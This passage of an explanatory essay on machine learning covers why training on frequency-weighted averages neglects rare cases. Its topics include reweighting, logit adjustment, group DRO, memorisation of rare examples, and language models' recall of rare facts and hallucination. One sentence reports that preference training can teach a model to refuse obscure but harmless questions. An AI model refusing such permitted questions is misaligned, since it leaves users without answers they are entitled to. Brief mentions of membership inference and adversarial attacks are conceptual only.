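These weights come from the data rather than from anyone's choice, and they can reflect accidents of how people collected it. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the medical tests they have had, so each weight records how often doctors ordered that combination of tests. The same weighting applies when someone chooses the finished model with the best average score. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) reports MIT research showing that such a model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

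Suppose that 99% of a hospital's surgical patients need no intensive care and 1% need ten days of it, and that a model has no information to tell them apart. It must predict the same number of days, *c*, for everyone. Its average squared error is

0.99 × *c*² + 0.01 × (10 − *c*)²

Most models learn by gradient descent, which changes the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Here the slope of the loss is

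2 × 0.99 × *c* − 2 × 0.01 × (10 − *c*) = 2(*c* − 0.1)

Suppose training starts at *c* = 5. The prediction is then wrong by five days for every patient, so each patient pulls on it equally hard. But the common patients together pull it down with a force of 9.9, while the rare ones pull it up with a force of 0.1. If each step is a tenth of the slope, the first step lowers the prediction from 5 to 4.02. As the prediction falls, the errors for common patients shrink and their pull weakens, while each rare patient pulls harder. Training stops at *c* = 0.1, where both forces equal 0.198.

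The prediction of 0.1 days, like the constant river forecast of 2 m, is the conditional mean. It is unbiased overall but wrong for every patient. It would be adequate for planning, since a thousand patients will need about 100 days of intensive care in total.

The hospital could count each rare patient several times in the loss.

| Weight on each rare patient | Prediction (days) | Squared error, common patients | Squared error, rare patients | Average squared error |
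|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 1.80 |
| 99 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A weight of 99 makes the two kinds of patient count equally in total, which moves the prediction to 5 and raises the average squared error from 0.99 to 25. The hospital would plan 5,000 days of intensive care for a thousand patients who need 100, and still would not know which patients to watch.

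If the model also has a blood test that is positive for every rare patient and negative for everyone else, it can predict 10 after a positive result and 0 after a negative one, with no error for either kind of patient. Changing the weights then doesn't change the predictions, because there is no error left to shift between the two kinds. The conflict therefore came from the missing blood test, and averaging only determined which patients had the larger errors.

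### When common and rare cases compete

Most real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose the blood test is positive for 90% of the rare patients and 1% of the common ones. Common patients are so numerous that they still make up slightly more than half of the positives, and the mean for patients who test positive is about 4.8 days. The average squared error drops from 0.99 to 0.57. But raising the prediction for the rare patients who test positive also raises it for the common patients with the same result, which makes it more accurate for the rare patients and less accurate for the common ones.

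A model can also be too simple to fit both the common and the rare cases. Say patients with a severity score of 0 need no days of care, those with a score of 1 need one day, and the rare ones with a score of 2 need ten. A straight line that fits the common patients predicts two days for the rare ones, and tilting it towards ten makes it wrong for some of the common patients. A curve can fit all three groups.

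A model may have the right information and the capacity to use it, yet still rely on something else. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Such a shortcut works for most patients but fails for the minority whose hospital marker suggests the wrong diagnosis, and these errors barely lower average accuracy on similar data.

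Having few rare examples causes a different problem. A random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of containing no rare patient. When it contains a few, a flexible model can memorise them without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, trained image classifiers on Places-LT, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place with between 5 and 4,980 training pictures each. With their preferred settings, the network correctly labelled 85% of the training pictures from the rarest classes but only 25% of new ones. For the most common classes, the figures were 82% and 35%. The rare classes therefore did worse on new pictures even though little conflict between rare and common classes remained on the training pictures.

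Timing matters as well. Zhu and colleagues work out the first training step for a classifier that begins by giving every class the same probability. If all the input features have the same positive value, the push on a class's score is proportional to

number of pictures in the class − average number of pictures per class

ImageNet-LT, another photograph collection, has 1,000 classes with an average of about 116 training pictures each. In an idealised first training step, a class with 1,280 pictures gets a push of +1,164, and a class with 5 pictures gets −111. This step therefore lowers the scores of rare classes, even on their own pictures. The calculation does not cover later steps.

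In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare by step 150, but it did not distinguish the two rare digits from each other until step 183. When they gave the rare examples more weight, the network had made similar progress on all these distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without reweighting eventually reaches the same solution, provided the model is large enough to fit every training example. Stopping early without reweighting therefore produces a model that has learned mostly the common cases, and reweighting helps most at that stage.

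How far rare cases lag depends on the optimiser as well as the loss. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. They compared three optimisers, which are rules for using the slopes of the loss to update the model's weights. The loss gave rare people the same small influence in all three runs. All three optimisers did very well on the frequent people. On the rare ones, plain gradient descent with momentum did poorly, the widely used Adam did better, and Muon, which gives the independent directions in each update roughly equal strength, did best.

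### The average patient fallacy

Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) argue in *The Average Patient Fallacy* that the usual training objective is flawed because it is a frequency-weighted average, which favours common presentations and neglects rare ones that may matter more. In their view, this contradicts the aim of precision medicine, which is to fit treatment to the individual. They give the example of a 23-year-old woman who developed severe respiratory failure after taking the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. Her doctors suspected an extremely rare reaction to the drug, but the hospital's early-warning system, trained largely on data from patients with sepsis, pneumonia and injuries, never raised an alert.

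Part of their argument is mathematical. Let *π* be the share of rare patients. Azhir and colleagues claim that, for standard loss functions,

pull of rare patients ≤ *π* / (1 − *π*) × pull of common patients

where "pull" is the size of each group's contribution to the gradient, the slope that guides training. With 1% rare patients, the rare group could then never pull more than 1/99 as hard as the common group.

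In the surgical example, the bound is exact at *c* = 5, where the forces were 0.1 and 9.9. It fails at every prediction below 5, and at 0.1 the two forces are equal. It can fail in other cases too, because it assumes that a rare patient's gradient is no larger than a common patient's. That may be roughly true at the start of training, but common patients stop contributing to the gradient once the model fits them, while the rare patients it still gets wrong keep contributing. When training settles at a minimum, the two forces cancel, so they are equal in size. With fewer rare patients than common ones, the bound can hold there only if both forces are zero.

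Azhir and colleagues also claim that, as *π* shrinks to zero, training approaches the model it would have produced from common patients alone. This is true of a model that must give everyone the same prediction, since the best prediction is 10*π* days, but not of the model with a perfect blood test, which predicts ten days after a positive result however rare positive results are. Even with the test, the claim can still hold when the training set is too small. If the condition affects one patient in 10,000, a training set of 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of containing no one with the condition, which leaves the model no examples from which to learn the rule.

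The clinical examples from Azhir and colleagues fit the conditions for competition better than they fit the bound. They report that 10–15% of Western patients with non-small-cell lung cancer carry an EGFR mutation, and that about 70% of carriers respond to a certain class of drugs, compared with 10% of unselected patients. Without the mutation test, a calibrated model can only predict a 10% chance of response for everyone. If 10% of patients carry the mutation, a model that includes the test result can predict 70% for carriers and about 3% for everyone else, with no special weighting. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, has features that overlap with those of a heart attack, including chest pain and the same changes in the blood and the electrocardiogram. Telling them apart may take a heart scan or a biopsy, and a delay of minutes can matter in giant cell myocarditis, the rarest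 form.

These examples illustrate the harm but don't show what caused it, because Azhir and colleagues don't compare how many patients a model misses when trained with and without frequency weighting. The warning system may have failed because it lacked the patient's drug history, or because its training data contained no such reaction, in which case giving rare cases more weight would not have helped. Their third example is eye screening, where they argue that a system with good overall accuracy "remains incompetent on rare variants" such as retinal vasculitis. They cite the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of cases of more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it, but these figures don't show how often it detects retinal vasculitis.

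The ethical argument survives these objections. How often a condition occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters, and a loss that weights patients only by frequency leaves out everything else. Azhir and colleagues propose to minimise

average loss on common patients + *λ* × average loss on rare patients

while keeping performance on common patients above a fixed floor. The floor guards against what they call the "reverse" fallacy, in which a model serves rare patients at an unacceptable cost to common ones. Applied to the surgical patients without a blood test, a ceiling of 1 on the squared error for common patients would hold the prediction at one day. The rare patients' squared error would fall only from 98 to 81.

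They describe the choice of *λ* as political and want panels of clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists to make it, with anyone who would set it near zero having to justify that choice. They also accept that averages are appropriate for vaccination programmes and emergency triage. This is sensible, though less of a departure than they suggest. They criticise cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some errors more than others, for treating symptoms, but their own objective does the same thing with weights chosen by a panel. They also propose monitoring the gap in performance between common and rare patients, but this gap can close without the model improving. In the surgical example, a prediction of five days closes it by making the model equally bad for everyone.

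### Reweighting

The simplest remedy, shown in the surgical table, is to give each case a weight inversely proportional to its class's frequency. The developer multiplies each case's loss by its weight and trains as usual. Copying rare cases (oversampling) or discarding common ones (undersampling) shifts the balance in a similar way.

Giving rare cases extra weight worsens calibration. If each rare case counts 99 times, a model that fits the weighted data multiplies the true odds by 99, so a real risk of 1% becomes a forecast of 50%, and a real risk of 10% becomes 92%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a popular variant that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. It cites Yang and colleagues, who built and externally validated 1,566 prediction models on four health databases. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not improve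 discrimination, and they led the models to overestimate risk. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, uncorrected models were at least as well calibrated as corrected ones in every scenario, and recalibrating the corrected models did not always fix the problem. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's own collection reported a measure of calibration.

Developers have an understandable reason to make these corrections. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) points out that a model that always predicts the majority class can have deceptively high accuracy. But a hospital that wants to catch more rare cases can often do so by lowering the risk threshold for an alarm, without changing the model's forecasts.

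Importance weights can also lose their effect in large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that they had surprisingly little effect as long as the network could separate the training data, even with wrong labels on 5% of the images in each class. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theory of why the effect fades as training goes on. Weights stopped mattering for the same reason once the surgical model had a perfect blood test, because a model that already fits every case has no error to redistribute. If such a model fails on new rare cases, it needs more examples, better features or an earlier stop to training.

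Weights also help only the groups that someone has defined. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, built 16 data sets in which the rare class contained several subgroups of different sizes. Across the data sets, a standard measure of discrimination had a correlation of 0.975 with performance on the largest subgroup and only 0.548 with performance on the smallest. After rebalancing, the gap between these correlations widened from about 0.44 to about 0.70. A good score for the rare class as a whole therefore became a worse guide to performance on its smallest subgroup, though this does not prove that accuracy on that subgroup fell.

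### Logit adjustment

A classifier usually gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. By Bayes' rule, each probability combines how well the evidence fits the class with how common the class is. Logit adjustment removes the effect of how common the class is. For a trained model, this means dividing each class's probability by its share of the training data, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of a common disease and a 10% chance of a rare one, and the diseases make up 99% and 1% of the data. Dividing gives 0.91 and 10, so after rescaling the rare disease gets 92%.

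The adjusted probabilities are for an imaginary hospital where both diseases are equally common, so they are as badly calibrated as those from reweighting. However, the developer still has the original forecasts and can use them to state risks. The adjustment also adds no information. If the symptoms do not help distinguish the diseases, the forecast changes from 99% and 1% to 50% and 50%.

A developer can instead adjust the scores during training, by adding

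*β* × log(number of training cases in the class)

to each class's score inside the loss, and leaving the addition out when the model makes predictions. Common classes get a head start in training that they lose afterwards. The model must therefore learn to recognise them from the evidence, and it gains less by favouring them merely because they are frequent. Setting *β* = 0 gives ordinary training, and *β* = 1 is the theoretically correct setting with unlimited data.

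Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet-LT. The table shows hit rates, the percentage of each class's test pictures that the network labelled correctly. Common classes have more than 100 training pictures, and rare classes have fewer than 20.

| Method | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
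| Adjustment after training | 61.4 | 47.6 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjustment during training, *β* = 1 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Adjustment during training, tuned *β* | 61.1 | 49.2 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| *β* = 1 with contrastive learning | 66.4 | 54.8 | 37.2 | 56.9 |

The adjustment with tuned *β* nearly quadrupled accuracy on rare classes and lowered it on common ones by about five percentage points. The rise in the last column depends partly on how Zhu and colleagues average, because they give a class with 5 training pictures as much weight as one with 1,280. If classes appeared in use as often as they do in the training data, accuracy would rise less, or perhaps fall. On Places-LT, raising *β* from 1.1 to 1.6 increased accuracy on rare classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and reduced it on common ones from 35.5% to 31.2%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this trade-off with other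 rebalancing methods.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to whether the trade-off can be avoided. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent pictures of the same class similarly and pictures of different classes differently. Combining it with the adjustment beat ordinary training on rare, middle and common classes. The networks were small, their design is about ten years old, and the training schedules differed, so the exact margins may not hold for current models. Still, the result fits the surgical example, since better features reduce the trade-off between accuracy on common cases and accuracy on rare ones.

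An adjustment cannot make up for missing examples. Zhu and colleagues also used a data set in which the most common class had 50,550 training pictures and the rarest had one. The tuned adjustment raised the hit rate for rare classes from 0.3% to 3.3% and lowered it for common classes from 45.5% to 40.9%.

One fixed correction per class is not always enough. Suppose a model underrates a rare disease in children and overrates it in adults. Raising the disease's score for everyone improves the forecasts for children but worsens those for adults. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Logit Adjustment* that no fixed offset can restore the best ranking when the same two classes need contradictory corrections in different contexts.

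Other ways of adapting a model to uneven data can reduce accuracy on common classes much more. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called CPL reduced accuracy on the common classes of an aerial photograph collection from 69.2% to 38.7%. The adapted model labelled 1,060 pictures from common classes as rare ones, up from 428. A newer method, BPA, brought accuracy on common classes to 72.9% without lowering accuracy on the rare ones. Most of CPL's loss of accuracy on common classes was therefore due to the method and was not necessary for helping the rare classes.

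### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the worst case. The developer divides the training data into groups and looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise, over all models, the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, …

In practice, each group has a weight *q_g*. The algorithm measures each group's loss *L_g*, multiplies the group's weight by exp(*η* × *L_g*), where *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then takes a training step on the reweighted loss and repeats. Suppose the surgical model starts at a prediction of 0.1 days with equal weights on the two groups, and *η* is 0.01. The losses of 0.01 and 98.01 change the weights to 27% for common patients and 73% for rare ones, which pushes the prediction up.

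Without a blood test, the worst-case answer is five days, the same as with a weight of 99, and the average squared error is again 25. Group DRO finds the weights automatically, but the average error rises just as much. For this reason, Azhir and colleagues argue that it may be too conservative for hospitals.

A high loss does not always mean poor performance. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech-recognition models on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss, and the usual loss for this task tends to be larger for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so it received a large weight although it was among the languages the models handled best. Group DRO raised the average error in all 14 combinations of model and training data, and it raised the error on the worst-performing language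 in seven of them.

Bartelds and colleagues then compared losses over roughly equal amounts of audio. They also divided each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant, so that a group that already had a large weight would gain less weight. The new version improved results for the worst language in all 14 combinations and had the lowest average error in 13. The character error rates (in per cent) for one of the models on two of the language sets show how much depends on these details.

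| Training method | Set 1: worst language | Set 1: average | Set 5: worst language | Set 5: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 60.8 | 23.4 | 90.0 | 26.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.6 | 30.5 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| Modified version | 56.8 | 22.9 | 57.5 | 24.3 |

In set 5, group DRO did much better on Japanese and somewhat worse on average, which is the trade-off its objective describes. In set 1, it did worse on both counts. *STaR-DRO* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task of assigning codes and sub-codes. Standard DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered the two accuracy measures by 2.11 and 1.35 points, whereas a steadier way of updating the weights raised both by 1.13 points.

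All of these methods require a group label for every case. Delzer and Bender compared several of them on small image data sets with very few minority cases, which are closer to medical practice than the usual benchmarks. They found that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible and that an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the minority was very small. Choosing settings such as *η* was also unreliable, because the validation data held back for that purpose contained so few minority cases. If a rare group has three validation cases, one lucky guess raises its measured accuracy by 33 percentage points.

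## Memorising rare examples, and what language models recall of rare facts

A group of three cases at least allows some comparison. But many kinds of case appear only once in training data, and a learner must then treat a single odd example as either a valid case of a rare kind or a mistake. Engineers who doubt a gauge reading can check the river, but a learning algorithm usually has only the example.

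### The single odd example

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, each with symptoms and a diagnosis. Common conditions account for 89% of patients. Another 10% belong to 1,000 uncommon kinds, each with frequency 1 in 10,000. The last 1% belong to 100,000 freak kinds, each with frequency 1 in 10 million. Suppose nobody can work out the diagnosis for an uncommon or freak kind from the other kinds. On average, about 368 of the uncommon kinds and 100 of the freak kinds will appear in the records exactly once.

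A learner cannot use frequency to separate the uncommon kinds from the freak kinds among these 468 records, because each record is the only one of its kind. The 368 uncommon kinds will account for 3.7% of future patients, so remembering their diagnoses improves accuracy. The 100 freak kinds will account for only 0.001%, so remembering theirs barely helps, but it doesn't reduce accuracy either. The learner therefore gets the lowest error by remembering all 468.

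Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. He first needed a definition of memorising, and he chose one that compares training with and without the example:

memorisation score = chance of a correct prediction on the example after training with it − the same chance after training without it

The chances come from random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. If a network labels a picture correctly in 95% of the runs that include it and 15% of the runs that leave it out, the score is the difference, 0.80. A typical picture might get 98% and 97%, for a score of 0.01, because the network can learn its label from similar pictures. A high score means the prediction depends on that one example, but the network has not necessarily stored a copy of the picture.

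In Feldman's model, the data contain many kinds of case, and the learner does not know in advance how common each one is. For many kinds, it cannot predict the label without having seen an example. He proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ* × expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong

Here *τ* is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the hospital it is about 0.79 in 10,000, and multiplying it by 468 gives the 3.7%.

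The argument depends on the size of *τ*. If the data contained only very common kinds and extreme outliers, *τ* would be close to zero, and ignoring odd examples would not increase the error. *τ* is larger for long-tailed data, which have many kinds with frequencies near 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Feldman illustrates this with a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the once-seen examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

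The same reasoning applies to examples that may be mislabelled, provided the recorded label is the most likely one. The harm from ignoring such an example is proportional to how much more likely the recorded label is than the alternatives. But if the data contains many correctly labelled pictures of the same kind as a mislabelled one, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can make its predictions worse.

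Shrinkage, which discounts extreme measurements, improved average accuracy for the batting averages because each early average was noisy and the other players' averages helped to correct it. In the hospital, however, the recorded diagnoses are mostly right and the other patients carry no information about them, so paying close attention to odd examples also gives the best average accuracy.

### What image classifiers memorised

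In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for these effects in real networks. Measuring memorisation directly would have required retraining many times without each example, or millions of runs for a data set of 50,000. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each picture was therefore missing from the training data of about 600 networks, which they could compare with the other 1,400.

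About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised pictures therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average. Feldman and Zhang found that these pictures were a mixture of unusual views and mistakes, as the theory predicts. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety, memorised far less.

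They also searched for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised the chance of correctly labelling a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set. Of those test pictures, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training picture. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike.

This is good evidence that single examples help networks with rare cases, but weaker evidence that networks *had to* learn the mislabelled pictures too. The second claim still depends on the theorem, which assumes that nothing distinguishes a useful odd example from a useless one.

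### Telling rare cases from noise

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption, complaining that researchers use "long tail" for three different problems. In class imbalance, a whole category is rare, like the photograph classes with five training pictures. Atypical cases are valid but unusual members of a category that may itself be common, such as a bird photographed from below. Noise consists of wrong labels and corrupted inputs. A remedy for noise can easily harm a model's handling of atypical cases, just as discounting gauge readings far from the rest can hide real floods.

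The survey describes tests by Carlini and colleagues that may separate valid rare examples from outliers. In these tests, separately trained models disagree less about the valid rare examples, and accuracy on them falls less when someone makes small changes to the input designed to fool the model. The tests use information that Feldman's basic model leaves out, because its examples have no features to compare. If the tests work well on a given data set, a learner can skip some of the erroneous examples without losing the rare cases. The theorem still applies to examples the tests cannot sort.

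Memorising also creates a privacy risk that the error rate does not measure. In a membership inference attack, an attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. The hospital's 100 freak records are the worst case, because memorising a freak combination of symptoms lets an attacker infer that the patient was treated there and adds almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

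Differential privacy, the standard formal protection, limits how much any single record can change the probability of any result. If the limit is a factor of 2.7 and there are ten equally likely diagnoses, adding the only record of its kind can raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 10% to at most 27%. The same limit has little effect on common conditions, because hundreds of records support each diagnosis. Feldman points out that this is why private training reduces accuracy more for rare subgroups than for common ones.

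Memorising atypical cases improves accuracy on similar cases, but Li and colleagues report that it also makes models easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. For example, marks on a stop sign can make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign.

Language models can memorise whole passages and sometimes reproduce copyrighted text word for word. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reduces this copying by keeping a model's word choices close to those of a second model trained only on openly licensed text. The method closed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the two models and left fluency and factual accuracy nearly unchanged. A developer can therefore suppress much verbatim copying without losing the facts a model has learned.

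### How recall depends on size and frequency

Scholarly references are a convenient test of rare facts because anyone can check them. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, which had about 1.2 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. The models produced 8,913 references. Each reference's quality score combined an automated check against several catalogues with another language model's judgement of its relevance, and a perfect reference scored 1.

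Smith co-founded the checking service, so his co-authors ran its validation without his ratings. The service agreed with human reviewers 94.4% of the time. It never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm some real ones.

For 16 models that use all their parameters on every word, Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = *σ*(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

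*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The curve explains 60% of the variance in quality across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. The formula gives these scores for the most and least common topics:

| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
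| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Larger models do better on both topics, but the largest model's predicted score on the rare topic is still well below the 70-billion-parameter model's score on the common one. A tenfold increase in model size has the same effect as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. They estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, so estimates this far outside the data are very rough.

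The kinds of error also changed with model size. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, produced 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models recalled less-cited work. Among correctly recalled references, the median number of citations was 2,419 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

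Smith and colleagues explain the curve as a ratio of signal to noise. A network stores each concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition, and retrieving one concept also picks up traces of the others. Random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, or 0.01 when *N* is 10,000. More training text about a concept strengthens its signal. The network recalls the concept once its signal rises above this interference, so it learns to recall rare concepts last.

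They get from this picture to the formula by assuming three power laws: signal strength grows as a power of frequency, usable dimensions as a power of model size, and frequency in the training data as a power of the number of works on the topic. Their data cannot test these separately, because only combinations of the exponents affect the curve. They chose the S-shape for convenience and did not derive it. They also had no access to the training data, and a topic with more works has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each. So the link between frequency and recall is well supported, while superposition is one plausible explanation for it. To show that frequency is the cause, researchers would have to train models on data in which they had deliberately varied it.

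### Facts that do not compress

A second large test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), supports the role of size. Its premise is that nobody can derive the year a museum opened. Storing the exact year takes about nine bits, even if the range is known to be 1500 to 2025, and earlier research suggests that networks store two to four bits of fact per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and removed 89 ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

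Some of that close fit comes from how Li built the test. He sorted questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a weaker model had answered correctly and a stronger one had not. This method favours a close relationship with size. Averaging also improves the fit. When Smith and colleagues used one average score per model, size explained 79% of the variance in their data.

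More surprisingly, Li found little or no improvement over time in factual recall among models of the same size. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if recall had followed the trend on reasoning tests, where small models have quickly caught up with older large ones. Better training methods therefore seem to improve skills, which consist of reusable patterns, much more than they improve the storage of isolated facts. Extended reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average but did not help on the most obscure questions.

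*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) traces how models lose rare knowledge at each stage, beginning with the frequency-weighted loss and the interference just described. Before training, software splits text into tokens, the units a model processes. Common English words usually get one token each, while rare names and words from less common languages break into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn. Later training on human preferences can teach a model to give generic answers or to refuse obscure but harmless questions.

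A model can fail to produce a rare fact even when it has stored it, because many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. Suppose a model gives a 92% probability to wrong answers it has often seen and 8% to the right one. A rule that keeps only the most likely answers, up to a total probability of 90%, will delete the right answer. This probably matters less than the other mechanisms, since without the rule the model would still be wrong 92% of the time.

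The harm extends beyond trivia to medicine. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant symptoms. Including a patient's symptoms does not help enough if the model has barely learned the disease.

### Why calibrated models make false statements

Larger models and better training could in principle solve the problem as described so far. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found a source of false statements that would remain even if a model had unlimited capacity and error-free training data.

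The proof uses the Good–Turing estimator, an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. It takes the share of a sample made up of kinds seen exactly once as an estimate of the share of future cases whose kind has never been seen, and it is accurate for large samples from any distribution. In the hospital example, 468 of the 10,000 records (4.7%) are the only ones of their kind. The share of future patients whose kind appears nowhere in the records is also 4.7%, with 3.7% from uncommon kinds that the sample missed and 1% from freak cases.

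Now take a model that generates statements of an arbitrary kind, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday. If 20% of the facts in its training data appear once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be ones it has never seen. A model that imitates the frequencies of real text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It cannot tell which of those are true, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

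rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents in which 20% of the facts appear only once, and there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, it generates a falsehood at least 19% of the time.

The assumptions are strict. Each document contains at most one fact, the world does not change, there is no prompt, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The last assumption fails wherever there is a pattern, as with someone who eats the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions of the result that relax this assumption. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of these becomes trivial once the training data are large enough, unless unseen facts also have similar probabilities. Kalai and Vempala also accept that real text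 may differ from their model in ways that lower the minimum rate.

The bound does not cover errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. It also does not make invented references statistically necessary, because most published articles appear many times in a large collection of text. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references because of limited capacity, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models invent fewer.

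### What kind of virtue calibration is

In the theorem, a model is "calibrated" if the statements it generates with a given probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability. Calibration in this sense concerns how often the model makes a statement, not whether it expresses the right amount of confidence in it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain every day. A forecaster who announces "30%" is calibrated and never says anything false. If the forecaster can say only "rain" or "dry", and chooses "rain" at random on 30% of days, the announcements match the frequency of rain but are wrong on 42% of days (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). Saying "dry" every day would be wrong on only 30%. A model that samples an answer is like the forecaster who picks at random. When asked for an unknown birthday, it names one date when it should spread probability over 365.

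The theorem shows that faithfully imitating the frequencies of text conflicts with stating only truths. It is not an argument against honest probabilities. A model that repeated only facts from its training data would never produce a false statement, but it would be miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense and could provide no facts beyond that data.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports a simulation that supports both parts of the theorem. False statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements.

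Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, nevertheless argue that calibration should become a main target for language models. They distinguish four questions: whether samples match a specified distribution, whether confidence matches correctness, whether answers cover the range of valid responses, and whether a model judges its own competence correctly. Kalai and Vempala's condition is closest to the first. A user asking about a rare disease needs the model's confidence to match its correctness, which does not require the model to imitate how often people write about the disease.

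Even good internal probabilities do not help a user who never sees them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes. The model has to convey them in its wording or decline to answer.

### Abstaining and looking things up

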